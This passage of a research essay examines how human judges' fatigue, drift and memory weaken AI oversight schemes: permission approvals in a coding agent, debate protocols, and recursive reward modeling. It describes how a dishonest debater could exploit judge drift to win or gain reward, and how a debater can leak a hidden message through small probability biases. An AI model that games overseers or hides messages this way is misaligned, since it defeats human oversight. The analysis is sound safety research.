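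### Approving an agent's requests

The best field evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It can ask the user's permission before running a command or changing a file, so its users make a long series of small oversight decisions.

Users give AI agents more freedom as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users automatically approve all actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and the share rises steadily with experience. But *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Anthropic study behind that report, found that users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9 percent. The experienced users had stopped approving each step and let the agent work until something needed correcting.

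This doesn't look like blind trust, but it isn't a clean measure of trust, because experienced users may set harder tasks, people who disliked the agent may have stopped using it, and the agent improved during the study. Interrupting the agent works only if the user notices the problem in time.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more worrying figure, that users approved 97 percent of permission requests. They rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans, so they don't simply agree to everything. Most permission requests are probably harmless, and a careful user would approve nearly all of them too, so we can't tell from the approval rate how carefully users read them.

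To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The low overall rate is still hard to dismiss, although the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had little to lose. The decline from 17 to 5 percent is harder to interpret. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest to click. Tiredness would also produce a decline. Growing trust is a plausible cause, since 50 harmless requests are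 good evidence that the next will be harmless, but the experiment doesn't separate it from these other explanations.

Some users turn their trust into a lasting setting. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing certain commands to run without asking, and 62 percent had at some point chosen not to be asked again about such commands or bypassed permission checks altogether. The notation for a stateful judge doesn't cover this, because it lets state change the judge's answers but doesn't let an earlier judgment determine which later queries reach the judge. A user who becomes suspicious a month later won't be asked for approval unless they remember to change the setting.

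### When more trust is the right response

Growing trust in an AI isn't a bias in itself. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker judged 87.7 percent of all the sentences correctly, while a majority vote of unassisted raters got 80.6 percent right. Raters who came to trust it more than themselves would have been right to, and would have made fewer mistakes than those who insisted on their own judgment. A stateless judge can't use that evidence, and it would be a mistake to design an oversight scheme around people who can't learn which tools work.

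Past results can be a poor guide to the present case, partly because an AI's reliability can vary between cases. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, while the raters' majority was right 71.3 percent of the time. Raters who always deferred to it would have gained about 7 percentage points of accuracy on the full set but lost about 11 on these sentences. Using the AI's verdict where it was confident and the raters' majority elsewhere gave 89.3 percent accuracy, better than either alone. Raters therefore need to know which cases the assistant is reliable on, as well as how reliable it is overall. Oversight schemes make this problem worse if they send raters mainly disputed or difficult cases, since the raters may have built up their trust on easier ones.

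Reliability can also change over time, for example after an update to the assistant. In the small model, where the judge's trust began at 0.6, the assistant might fall from 90 percent accuracy to 50 percent. If that happens after 20 answers, the judge's trust will typically drop below 0.75 after about 6 more, and the judge will stop deferring. If it happens after 200 answers, the judge will typically keep deferring for about 114 more, and will get about 28 fewer answers right than without deferring. The longer record made the judge's estimate more precise, but it also made the judge slower to notice that the estimate was out of date. A judge who gives recent results more weight would notice sooner but would also overreact to ordinary runs of bad luck.

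Both calculations assume that the judge learns whether each suggestion was right, but human oversight is often needed because that is hard to find out. Without feedback, a judge may count every suggestion that passes a quick check as a success, as some of Recchia and colleagues' participants seem to have done. The count c then rises with each plausible answer, right or wrong, and an assistant trained on earlier human judgments may be especially good at producing such answers. Trust can therefore keep growing while the assistant's accuracy stays the same or falls.

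## What a judge with memory does to debate

In debate, the human judge rules on one narrow point and the two AI debaters do the rest of the work, so the judge's memory and tiredness should matter less. But the proofs that debate works require the debaters to predict the judge's answers, sometimes to within a fraction of a percentage point, and a judge whose answers depend on memory and tiredness is harder to predict.

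### Checking a single step

The simplest protocol in Brown-Cohen et al. (2023) is for a judge who always gives the same answer to the same question. The task is a long computation, which can be a plan in ordinary language, and some of its steps are questions to a human. Debater A writes out the result of every step, and debater B names a step that B claims is wrong. The verifier, the procedure that picks the winner, looks only at that step and the earlier results it uses, and asks a human at most one question. A wins if the step is right; otherwise B wins.

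Under these assumptions the guarantee is perfect. If A's conclusion is true, A can write out the correct steps and no challenge will succeed. If the conclusion is false, some step must be wrong, and B can find it by carrying out the computation.

A stateful judge can easily break this guarantee. Suppose a plan contains a thousand human questions, and A correctly predicts a rested judge's answer to every one. A tired judge would answer five of them differently. If B can work out which five, it challenges one of them and wins. A loses even though the tired judge agrees with 99.5 percent of its predictions, because B chooses the question.

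### Predicting how often a judge says yes

A judge who is merely inconsistent would cause the same trouble, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a second protocol in which A predicts probabilities instead of answers. At each step:

1. A states the probability that the result will be "yes". If the step is a human question, this is the chance that a human would say yes.
2. The debaters generate a random number that neither controls, and use it to draw a result with the probability A stated.
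3. B either lets the step stand or challenges A's probability.
4. After a challenge, the verifier collects r human answers to the question. A loses if the share of yeses differs from the stated probability by 1/(4d) or more, and otherwise wins.

If B never makes a challenge, the result of the last step decides the debate.

The numbers r and d depend on how sensitive the computation is to small changes in the judge. Suppose we replace the judge with another stateless judge whose chance of saying yes differs by at most δ on every question. The computation is K-Lipschitz if this always changes the chance of a final "yes" by less than K × δ. A computation that asks one question and returns the answer has a K of about 1. A computation that asks a hundred questions and says yes only if every answer is yes can have a K of about 100. If all hundred answers were certain to be yes, lowering the chance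 of each by 0.1 percentage points would lower the chance of a final yes by nearly 10 percentage points.

The protocol sets

d = 150K (rounded up)

r = 192 × d² × log 100

where log is the natural logarithm.

### Where the proof needs independent answers

The definition of the judge already includes independence, and the proof uses it whenever someone estimates a probability from a sample. Both debaters make such estimates by sampling from their own predictions of human answers. Software can keep those samples independent, but the verifier's r answers come from people.

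Repeating debates to reduce the error rate also requires the debates to be independent. If a true claim wins 60 percent of the time, the majority of about 130 independent debates favours it 99 percent of the time. Suppose instead that the judge's mood makes true claims win 75 percent of debates on good days and 45 percent on bad days, and that the two kinds of day are equally common. The average is still 60 percent, but the majority of 131 debates held on one day would be right only about 56 percent of the time, which is worse than a single debate.

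The proof also makes the less obvious assumption that the probability at each step depends only on the results that step reads. Under this assumption, if a question about one study doesn't mention the previous study, the previous study can't affect the answer. Taking more samples doesn't remove this assumption.

### How small the tolerance is

For K = 1, d is 150, so the tolerance 1/(4d) is 1/600, or 0.17 percentage points. r is then about 19.9 million human answers for one challenge.

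Beck and colleagues estimated a drift of 2.8 points over 50 tweets, which is 17 times this tolerance. At that rate, the drift would reach the tolerance after three tweets.

Suppose A states that a judge will say yes 75 percent of the time, which is right for a rested judge. B challenges, and the verifier collects its 20 million answers in sessions of 50, during which the judges drift as the tweet labellers did. They say yes an average of 73.6 percent of the time over a session. A's prediction is off by 1.4 points, about eight times the tolerance, so A almost certainly loses, and collecting more answers would only confirm the result. B can win without finding a mistake, just by knowing that the judges will be tired. The estimate of the drift is uncertain, but even a tenth of it would use up most of the tolerance.

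Correlation between answers can do similar damage without any drift. Suppose a question divides people evenly and any two answers have a correlation of 0.0001, which would be extremely hard to detect. The average then has a standard deviation of at least half a percentage point, three times the tolerance, however many people answer.

The protocol can work with smaller constants. By Hoeffding's inequality, the verifier gets the same accuracy with 32 in place of 192, which reduces the number of answers from 19.9 million to 3.3 million. We can also reduce d to 12K. The steps of the published proof then still give true claims at least a 56 percent chance of winning and false claims at most a 48 percent chance, and independent repeats can widen that gap. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use different constants in a computer-checked version of the proof, and advise readers to trust those constants if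 in doubt.

The table compares the published constants with the looser ones. The looser figures are a recalculation for illustration, not a published result.

| Computation | Constants | Tolerance | Human answers per challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | Published | 0.17 points | 19.9 million |
| K = 1 | Looser | 2.1 points | 21,000 |
| K = 10 | Published | 0.017 points | 2.0 billion |
| K = 10 | Looser | 0.21 points | 2.1 million |

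In both versions, the tolerance shrinks as 1/K and the number of answers grows as K². Better constants can't change how the tolerance scales, because a dishonest debater can shift every stated probability by just under the tolerance without losing a challenge, which can move the probability of a final yes by up to K times the tolerance. For a false claim, that probability starts as high as 1/3 and has to stay below 1/2, so K times the tolerance has to stay below 1/6, even if the verifier measures perfectly.

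For K = 1, this sets a limit of 17 points, so a 2.8-point drift is well within it. The limit falls to 2.8 points for K = 6 and to 0.17 points for K = 100. Drift is therefore manageable when a computation depends only slightly on each human answer, but serious when it depends on a long chain of judgments that all have to be right.

Drift also does less harm when A predicts it. If A states the tired judge's probabilities and the verifier consults equally tired judges, the protocol correctly computes what tired judges would conclude. For K = 1, a 2.8-point drift then changes the chance of a final yes by no more than 2.8 points. Most of the damage in the example arose because A's stated probabilities described different judges from the ones the verifier consulted.

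Training would push A towards predicting how the actual judges rule. After training, no human takes part, and the system accepts A's output unless B objects. If the judges were tired during training, the debaters may keep applying a tired judge's standards afterwards.

### A fresh judge or one who has done the work?

In the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning, a person has to leave out any study with a clear flaw. Someone who carried out the whole plan would judge the studies one after another. By the fortieth, they would know which faults are common in the field, but they might also be tired or comparing the study with a very good one they had just read.

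The question "What would a human say about the fortieth study?" therefore has two reasonable meanings, which are the same for a stateless judge. It could mean the answer of someone who sees only that study, a draw from H(x₄₀, s₁), or of someone who has already judged the other thirty-nine, a draw from H(x₄₀, s₄₀).

Suppose a fresh reader would call the study flawed 50 percent of the time, and a person who had read the other studies would do so 70 percent of the time. If A states 70 percent and the verifier asks fresh readers, A loses by a wide margin. If A states 50 percent, A wins the challenge, but the finished review may differ from the one a careful human reviewer would have produced.

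In practice, the protocol uses a fresh reader, because the verifier shows people only the disputed step. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues want debate to verify any solution that a person could verify through extremely extensive reflection, and people learn as they reflect, which suggests a judge with memory. Neither kind of judge is always better, because a judge who remembers earlier steps knows more by the later ones but is also more tired.

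The Lipschitz condition doesn't limit the difference between the two readings, because it compares only stateless judges. Suppose the plan is to ask a reviewer the same borderline question twice and mark the study as doubtful if the answers differ. A stateless reviewer who says yes half the time will give different answers half the time, but one who remembers the first answer and repeats it never will. Each answer, taken alone, still has a 50 percent chance of being yes, so checking A's probabilities with fresh readers would find nothing wrong.

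### Writing the history into the question

One possible fix is to include the history in the query. The question about the fortieth study would then come with the other thirty-nine and the verdicts on them, which settles which answer A has to predict: the answer of someone who had read it all.

It also removes much of the saving in human effort. If each study takes five minutes to read, 21,000 fresh readers who read one study each need about 1,800 hours in total to answer a challenge. If each has to read forty studies, they need about 71,000 hours.

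A written history of a judge's earlier cases doesn't recreate the judge's state. Reading that someone has judged thirty-nine studies doesn't make the reader tired, and reading the verdicts may not teach them what judging the studies would have. If the debaters shorten the history to save time, they can steer the judge by choosing which earlier cases to mention.

A simpler version uses the same reference state for every query. The designers could define the correct answer as the one a trained judge would give at the start of a session. That would give A one clear target, and any drift from it would count as measurement error. This version loses whatever the judge would have learned from earlier steps, but it is probably the most natural reading of the existing theorems.

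### Debaters can be reset and judges cannot

Many debate protocols rely on cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent that has no memory of some or all of the debate. UK AISI describes it as a response to earlier human experiments, in which debaters could win by using ambiguous language. For example, a debater might call an effect "significant", meaning statistically reliable, and later use the word as if it meant large. A copy of the debater saved just after the first use can't tailor its answer to the later argument. If the opponent asks the copy what "significant" meant, the answer will expose the switch.

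The 2023 protocol also uses copies to produce its random numbers. Each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers and keeps the fractional part. Because neither copy can adjust its number to fit the other's, the result is truly random if either number is.

Cross-examination is hard to test with people because human debaters can't forget on request. An experimenter could question a teammate who had seen only the early rounds, but the teammate might have understood a word differently from the start.

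A human judge can't come to the same debate fresh a second time, and no part of the protocol compensates for this. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI judges favoured debaters partly because of the order in which their arguments appeared. The researchers therefore had the AI judges rule on each debate twice, with the debaters' positions swapped. This method can't remove the bias from an individual human judge, who would already know the arguments and have an opinion about who won before the second reading.

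### Errors that change with the judge's state

Irving's error-fraction rule allows for a judge who is wrong on at most a fraction ε of a known distribution of questions, even if nobody knows which ones. At the start, the debater attacking a claim picks a set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the distribution, and may then replace the judge's answer to any question in the set. If the claim's defender can still win, the argument doesn't depend on the judge being right about any particular set of that size.

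Some changes in the judge's state don't require a larger ε. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1 percent of questions every day, but a different 1 percent each day. The attacker picks a new set for each debate, so an ε of 1 percent is enough as long as the judge's state stays the same throughout the debate. If the state changes between two questions in one debate, the set may have to cover the errors of both states, which could total 2 percent.

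Steering is a harder problem. Suppose a judge is wrong about 0.5 percent of questions when rested and 5.5 percent when tired, and is tired a tenth of the time, so the average error rate is 1 percent. A defender who can tire the judge with long arguments will face a judge who is wrong 5.5 percent of the time, so an ε of 1 percent is far too small. An ε based on an experiment with rested volunteers would be even smaller, at 0.5 percent. The rule would still work if ε covered the error rate in the judge's worst reachable state, but a larger ε makes it harder to win with a sound argument.

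### Stability in prover-estimator debate

In the 2025 prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one AI system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it disputes, marks that probability as too high or too low, and splits the subclaim further. A human answers only in the last round. The estimator does not have to locate a flaw that neither system can find, because it can express doubt by giving low probabilities.

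An honest prover can be sure of winning only if the argument is stable. An argument that breaks a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if the claim has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. In the paper's example, the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. This claim has ρ = 4.

The definition of stability allows errors to be correlated, which matters for a judge with moods. Suppose that on 5 percent of days a judge wrongly rejects a random quarter of the favourable studies, enough to remove the majority. Each favourable study has a 1.25 percent chance of wrongful rejection, but the overall claim fails on 5 percent of days, exactly four times as often. An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. The corrected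 version of July 2026 limits only each subclaim's individual chance of error, so it covers any pattern of correlated errors.

Stability still doesn't make the protocol safe from a stateful judge, because the theorem uses stability to control errors in the estimator's probabilities and treats the human answer in the last round as fixed. If we apply the same reasoning to human errors, they can grow by a factor of ρ at each level. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a 1 percent error rate at the bottom could become 64 percent at the top. UK AISI has called for experiments with people on how small changes affect oversight protocols, and the judge's state would be a natural thing to vary.

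Another weakness is that the rewards grow from round to round. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the initial reward for answering the original question correctly is at most 1/256, or about 0.004. In the last round, the prover earns the difference between the human answer and the estimator's probability if it predicts the direction correctly. If the prover knows that the judge has drifted by 2.8 percentage points and the estimator doesn't, the prover gains 0.028 on average in that round, about seven times the maximum reward for answering the original question correctly.

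An honest prover could earn this extra reward too, so the reward doesn't automatically favour lying. But training would favour arguments that lead to questions on which the judge drifts most, whether or not the original claim is true. Developers are also supposed to use the prover's average payoff to check whether training has succeeded, and a prover that exploited drift could pass that check while giving wrong answers. The advantage disappears if the estimator can predict the drift as well as the prover can.

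Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume stability only to ensure that honest provers can win. An honest estimator can defeat a false argument even when it is unstable. If the judge's state only made good arguments less stable, the protocol would therefore become less useful but not less safe. Private knowledge of that state is more dangerous because it can help the dishonest side.

### Small biases over many rounds

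Holland and colleagues show that a debater can pursue a second aim without losing debates. In their example, a debater arguing that a bridge is unsafe also wants to convey that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can choose evidence that supports the first claim and hints at the second.

In the mathematical version, the debater raises or lowers every probability it states by a small amount Δ, depending on the hidden message. If Δ is below 1/(16d), this hardly affects the debater's chance of winning. But over T rounds, the amount of information revealed about the message grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until nearly all of it has been revealed.

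For K = 1, the limit on Δ is about 0.04 points, and Δ²T reaches 1 only after almost six million rounds. The exact number depends on a constant that the theorem does not specify, but the calculation suggests that this channel is slow. Framing in ordinary language could work much faster. The debater also has more to gain when the judge has memory, because a hint in one debate could influence verdicts in later ones.

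The proposed defence averages the differences between A's probabilities and human answers over the last W rounds. A steady bias shows up in this average even if it is too small to notice in one round. With W = 100, the tolerance for the average is one tenth of the tolerance for a single step, or about 0.017 points when K = 1.

This defence assumes that the human answers are a fixed standard. If the judges drift steadily, an honest debater who predicts rested judges will appear steadily biased. A drift of 0.017 points would then be enough for B to win a challenge. The check makes the protocol ten times more sensitive to both bias in the debater and drift in the judges.

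### Few questions leave little time to drift

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the best theoretical reason to think that state matters less in debate than in other schemes. For any problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the verifier must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. For an input of a million bits, the verifier must read about 20.

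One debater writes out a computation and the other points to a mistake. Most of the 20 bits the verifier reads specify where the mistake is, and three more give the disputed value and the two values it depends on, so a person doing the checking would make about one real decision per debate. Nobody tires noticeably during a single question, and a debate has few chances to put an earlier case in front of the judge.

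However, the result applies to a verifier that follows a fixed rule and debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many questions about human values a debate would need. Checking one stated probability in the 2023 protocol took thousands or millions of answers, so the number of questions may be large when answers vary.

Even at one question per debate, people who judge many debates may learn a good deal about the debaters along the way.

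### What happens when people judge debates

Experiments with human judges show this kind of learning. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people acted as both judges and debaters between February and August 2023. They debated questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Judges reached the right answer in 84 percent of debates between humans, compared with 74 percent of consultancies, in which one human expert argued for a randomly assigned answer.

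Michael and colleagues let each person judge only one question per story, which prevented one kind of carry-over. They encouraged another kind by telling judges the correct answer after every debate, so that judges could correct their mistakes and get as close as possible to the best way of judging. They note that such feedback may not be available when an AI debate system is in use.

The judges developed shared standards over time. Nobody told them to punish lies heavily, but they usually ruled firmly against a debater caught in an obvious one. Michael and colleagues write that a judge's decisions depend on the judge's picture of how debaters behave and how skilled they are. That picture is a form of state, and it probably helped, because a stateless judge could not have learned from experience that a debater caught lying is usually defending the wrong answer.

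Judges' memory makes the comparison between debate and consultancy harder to interpret. Michael and colleagues added consultancy only in June, so the consultancy judges may have been more experienced on average. The ten-point gap understates the benefit of debate if practice made these judges better, but overstates it if they had learned habits that work only when two debaters argue. The researchers partly controlled for such differences.

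Their significance test also assumes that all the sessions are independent, which they acknowledge isn't strictly true. If dependence increased the variance of the difference by about 10 percent, the reported p-value of 0.04 would rise to 0.05. Dependence could also reduce the variance, because many of the same people judged both kinds of session and their individual strengths would partly cancel out. The result is encouraging, but the evidence may be weaker or stronger than the p-value suggests.

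Khan and colleagues ran a larger study with AI debaters and similar stories, using each story only once. They trained 30 judges and kept 21, who were right 88 percent of the time with debate and 78 percent with consultancy. The researchers chose judges by the quality of their explanations and their agreement with one another, to avoid selecting them by their knowledge of the right answers. That method is sensible when nobody has an answer key, but it may favour people who share the same standards and make the same mistakes. The training also gave the judges some common history, so their accuracy may not predict how newcomers would do.

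Both studies used unfamiliar fictional stories, so judges began with little idea of the answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges who arrived with strong views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about Covid-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged factual claims before and after hearing from AI systems. The two groups differed in their starting state s₁.

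Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, from 64.2 to 71.1 percent for the mainstream group and from 62.0 to 69.0 percent for the sceptics. With a single AI consultant, the sceptics' accuracy rose by five points and the mainstream group's fell by about seven. This suggests that debate may be less sensitive than consultancy to what judges already believe, but the difference in sensitivity was not significant (p = 0.13).

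Rahman and colleagues collected 448 sessions of each kind, and participants averaged 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies. Their statistical models let accuracy vary between people but have no term for session order, so they can't show whether anyone improved. But each session began with a judgment the person made before seeing any AI argument. Comparing these initial judgments from a person's early and late sessions, on claims of similar difficulty, would show whether taking part in debates had changed how they judged on their own.

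## What a judge with memory does to recursive reward modeling

A tired judge in a debate may decide one dispute wrongly, but recursive reward modeling uses people's judgments as training data, so the judgments a tired person makes in one afternoon can affect every output the reward model scores from then on. An assistant trained on skewed judgments may also skew the next ones, because it helps people make them.

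### The scheme, layer by layer

Leike and colleagues propose that people first judge an agent's outputs unaided, then train the agent with a reward model fitted to those judgments. The trained agent helps people judge a more capable agent, which they train with a new reward model, and the cycle repeats.

One of their examples is an agent that runs experiments and writes research papers. Its assistant reviews whether the experiments were sound and the paper reports the results accurately. The scheme requires each assistant's task to be simpler and narrower than the task of the agent above it. At higher layers, the user does less of the evaluation and leaves more details to assistants the user has come to trust.

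Unlike debate, recursive reward modeling is supported mostly by argument rather than proof. Leike and colleagues do prove that if aligned behaviour is possible, some reward function would produce it, such as one that rewards the agent only while its history counts as aligned. But the proof doesn't show that human feedback leads to that function. For that, they assume that a system can learn users' intentions accurately enough and that judging a result is often easier than producing it. They support the second assumption by analogy with mathematical problems whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find.

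If reward modeling yields aligned agents and errors stay bounded from layer to layer, they say, one could argue that every agent in the hierarchy is aligned, much as in a proof by induction. They call the accumulation of errors an important open question and warn that the approach may not succeed. Bowkis and colleagues identify another assumption, that a single person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. A stateful judge makes that assumption harder to defend and the question of accumulating errors more urgent.

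### Fitting rewards to comparisons

Raters usually compare two responses, and the reward model looks for scores that explain their choices. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the chance that response A beats response B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

Pr[A beats B] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 gives A a 50 percent chance, a gap of 1 gives it 73 percent, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 percent. To fit the rewards, developers multiply the probabilities of all the choices people made and look for the rewards that make the product largest:

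L(r) = σ(r(w₁) − r(l₁)) × σ(r(w₂) − r(l₂)) × … × σ(r(wₙ) − r(lₙ))

Here wᵢ is the winner of the i-th comparison and lᵢ is the loser. In practice, software maximises the logarithm of L, which turns the product into a sum.

Multiplying the probabilities of the choices is correct only if one choice doesn't help predict another once the rewards are known. If the two-mood reviewer from earlier chose A with probability 0.7 in one mood and 0.3 in the other, two choices made in the same mood would both be A 29 percent of the time, but multiplying gives 25 percent.

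Statisticians have studied this problem. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, notes that comparisons are independent when a different person makes each one, but may not be when one person makes several. Ignoring the dependence makes the error bars too narrow. She reviews models that allow for it, for instance by giving each judge their own random effects, and says that numerical difficulties complicate their use.

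### Adding the judge's state

Comparisons do remove the effect of one kind of state. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. A strict mood that lowers a rater's opinion of both responses equally therefore doesn't change which one they choose, though it would change a pass-or-fail verdict.

State matters in a comparison when it changes what the rater values. Suppose the employment-law reviewer compares a long answer, which explains an exception to the rule, with a short one that omits it. We can add a term b(s) for the effect of the reviewer's state:

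Pr[long beats short] = σ(r(long) − r(short) + b(s))

If tiredness makes the short answer more attractive, b(s) is negative when the reviewer is tired. The reward model doesn't receive s as an input, so it learns a gap that matches the overall share of choices. The table shows what it learns, with unlimited data, when the long answer is truly better by 1.

| Raters' state | Long answer wins | Learned gap |
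|---|---|---|
| b is always 0 | 73% | 1.00 |
| b is +1 or −1, equally often | 69% | 0.80 |
| b is 0 or −1, equally often | 62% | 0.47 |
| b is always −1 | 50% | 0 |

In the second row, the state favours neither answer on average, but the learned gap still shrinks by a fifth. A state of +1 raises the long answer's chance from 73 to 88 percent, while a state of −1 lowers it from 73 to 50 percent, so the two don't cancel. The long answer still gets the higher reward. Developers could compensate by letting the agent pursue reward more strongly if every gap shrank by the same proportion. But state affects fuzzy judgments more than clear-cut ones, so the reward model may undervalue sound legal judgment relative to, for example, correct arithmetic.

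The problem is more serious when a rater's state correlates with the kind of item being rated. Suppose rested raters compare answers from an older system in the morning, and tired raters, with b = −1, compare answers from a newer system in the afternoon. The reward model learns a gap of 1 for the older answers and 0 for the newer ones. Its inputs include the text but not the time of day, so it learns to give newer answers no reward for explaining the exception. More afternoon labels would reinforce this error.

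Leniency causes the same problem when people pass or fail single answers. If a reviewer's pass rate rose from 60 to 70 percent as they tired, and newer outputs always came at the end of the session, a reward model fitted to those verdicts would rate the newer outputs 0.44 higher on the same scale, even if their quality were the same.

The training process makes this kind of mix-up likely. Leike and colleagues recommend collecting feedback while the agent trains, because agents learn to exploit a reward model that no longer changes. Raters are therefore at their most experienced, most set in their habits and perhaps most trusting of the agent when they see its newest outputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotator drift and unfamiliar outputs from the trained system as separate sources of error in preference data. When feedback continues throughout training, both can happen at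 once, and the labels alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

### What the reward model keeps

Once trained, a reward model is a stateless judge. It gives the same text the same score whether the text comes first or ten-thousandth. But its training labels came from people in a particular mix of states, and its scores reflect that mix. Resting the raters won't change the scores unless someone collects new labels and retrains the model.

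*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves theorems about hidden context, which is anything that influences raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. A rater's state fits this definition. One of the paper's own examples is preferences that vary with the day of the week.

They prove that a reward model trained in the usual way ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average chance of beating the other responses in the data. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with all pairs equally common, and a reward model that can fit any scores.

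This ranking can go against the raters' usual preference. Suppose raters compare four answers: the long one with the exception, a good short one and two weaker short ones. Attentive raters put the long answer first and the good short one second. Hurried raters put the good short answer first and the long one last. If 60 percent of judgments come from attentive raters, the long answer beats each rival 60 percent of the time. The good short answer beats the long one only 40 percent of the time but always beats the other two, so it wins 80 percent of its comparisons on average and the reward model gives it the higher score.

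In this example, the short answer ranks first once hurried judgments make up a little over a quarter of the data. If the data contained only the long answer and the good short one, hurried judgments would need to make up more than half. So a state's influence depends partly on what else people happened to compare. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, though here the groups can be the same people at different hours.

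Comparisons also don't record how strongly a rater prefers one answer to another. A tired rater may slightly prefer an answer without a safety warning, but when alert, the same rater would see that omitting the warning is dangerous. If the tired judgments are more common, the answer without the warning wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, even with unlimited data.

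Hidden context can still leave a detectable trace. Researchers trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score, using a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The text explained 53 percent of the variation in scores when the two halves were combined, compared with 89 and 77 percent for each half alone. Those raters had different instructions, though, which is a much larger difference than an afternoon's fatigue would make. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) adds that this method ignores context that persists across one annotator's judgments. If a mood lasted a whole session and affected forty labels, the method couldn't identify it as their shared cause.

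### From skewed labels to skewed behaviour

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe how a shift in raters' state could affect the trained system. They suggest that people who work for long periods with distressing material may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation.

In this model, a fraction f of judgments come from raters in the altered state. That state changes a rater's chance of making a given choice by δ, so the overall chance shifts by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a response that would have won 50 percent of comparisons wins 53 percent, and its reward advantage rises from 0 to about 0.12.

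Training can turn a small tilt in the labels into a large tilt in behaviour. Developers usually penalise an agent, with strength λ, for moving away from its starting behaviour. If training finds the best trade-off between reward and penalty, an extra reward of Δr multiplies the odds of the favoured response by e^(Δr/λ). For Δr = 0.12, the odds rise by 13 percent when λ is 1 and more than triple when λ is 0.1. Real training won't match the formula exactly.

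The paper is a plan for an audit, and all these numbers are illustrative. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say direct evidence about preference ranking is limited. The most direct of their five predictions is that raters' preference for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing material, but testing it requires companies' own records of their raters. Outsiders could check whether AI models are especially validating when users are distressed, but the researchers acknowledge that a company might have chosen that tone deliberately.

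### Passing bias from one layer to the next

With a single reward model, the damage is limited to the agent trained on it, but in recursive reward modeling that agent helps people judge the next one. An assistant trained by tired raters might write summaries that leave out exceptions, and people who rely on those summaries may not notice when the next system leaves them out too.

A toy model shows when such errors accumulate. It isn't a published result. Let bₖ be the extra reward that the reward model at layer k wrongly gives to short answers. Let a be the bias that people's own state adds at each layer, and let c be the fraction of the previous layer's bias that the assistant passes on:

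bₖ = a + c × bₖ₋₁

The first layer has no assistant, so b₁ = a. If c is below 1, the bias settles at a / (1 − c). The table uses a = 0.02, which would shift a 50/50 choice by only half a percentage point.

| c | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 | No limit |
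| 1.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.52 | No limit |

A bias of 0.20 turns an even choice into a 55 percent preference for the short answer. In a hierarchy of two or three layers, c hardly matters, and the bias stays below 0.08 in every row. In a tall hierarchy, c matters more than a, since halving a halves the final bias, while lowering c from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces it to a fifth.

Although people don't copy everything an assistant suggests, c can exceed 1 because training can magnify the bias before the assistant passes it on. Under Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's formula, a reward bias of b shifts the assistant's log odds by b/λ. If people absorb a fraction g of that shift, then c = g/λ. With λ = 0.1, c is 0.5 if people absorb 5 percent of the shift and 1 if they absorb 10 percent. Keeping the assistant closer to its starting behaviour lowers c but limits how much the assistant can learn.

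No experiment described here measures c. It is probably above zero, because the research on anchoring found that people lean towards an assistant's answer even when it is wrong, and it may rise as people come to trust their assistants. Leike and colleagues suggest using several assistants together, or training assistants to look for one another's mistakes, which could reduce c.

The direction of each layer's bias also matters. If a were +0.02 or −0.02 at random, independently at each layer, the biases would partly cancel. With c = 0.9, the typical size of the long-run bias would be about 0.05 instead of 0.20. But Leike and colleagues consider a single user who gives feedback at every level. That person's habits and changed standards would affect every layer, probably in the same direction.

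### Choice blindness and unstable labels

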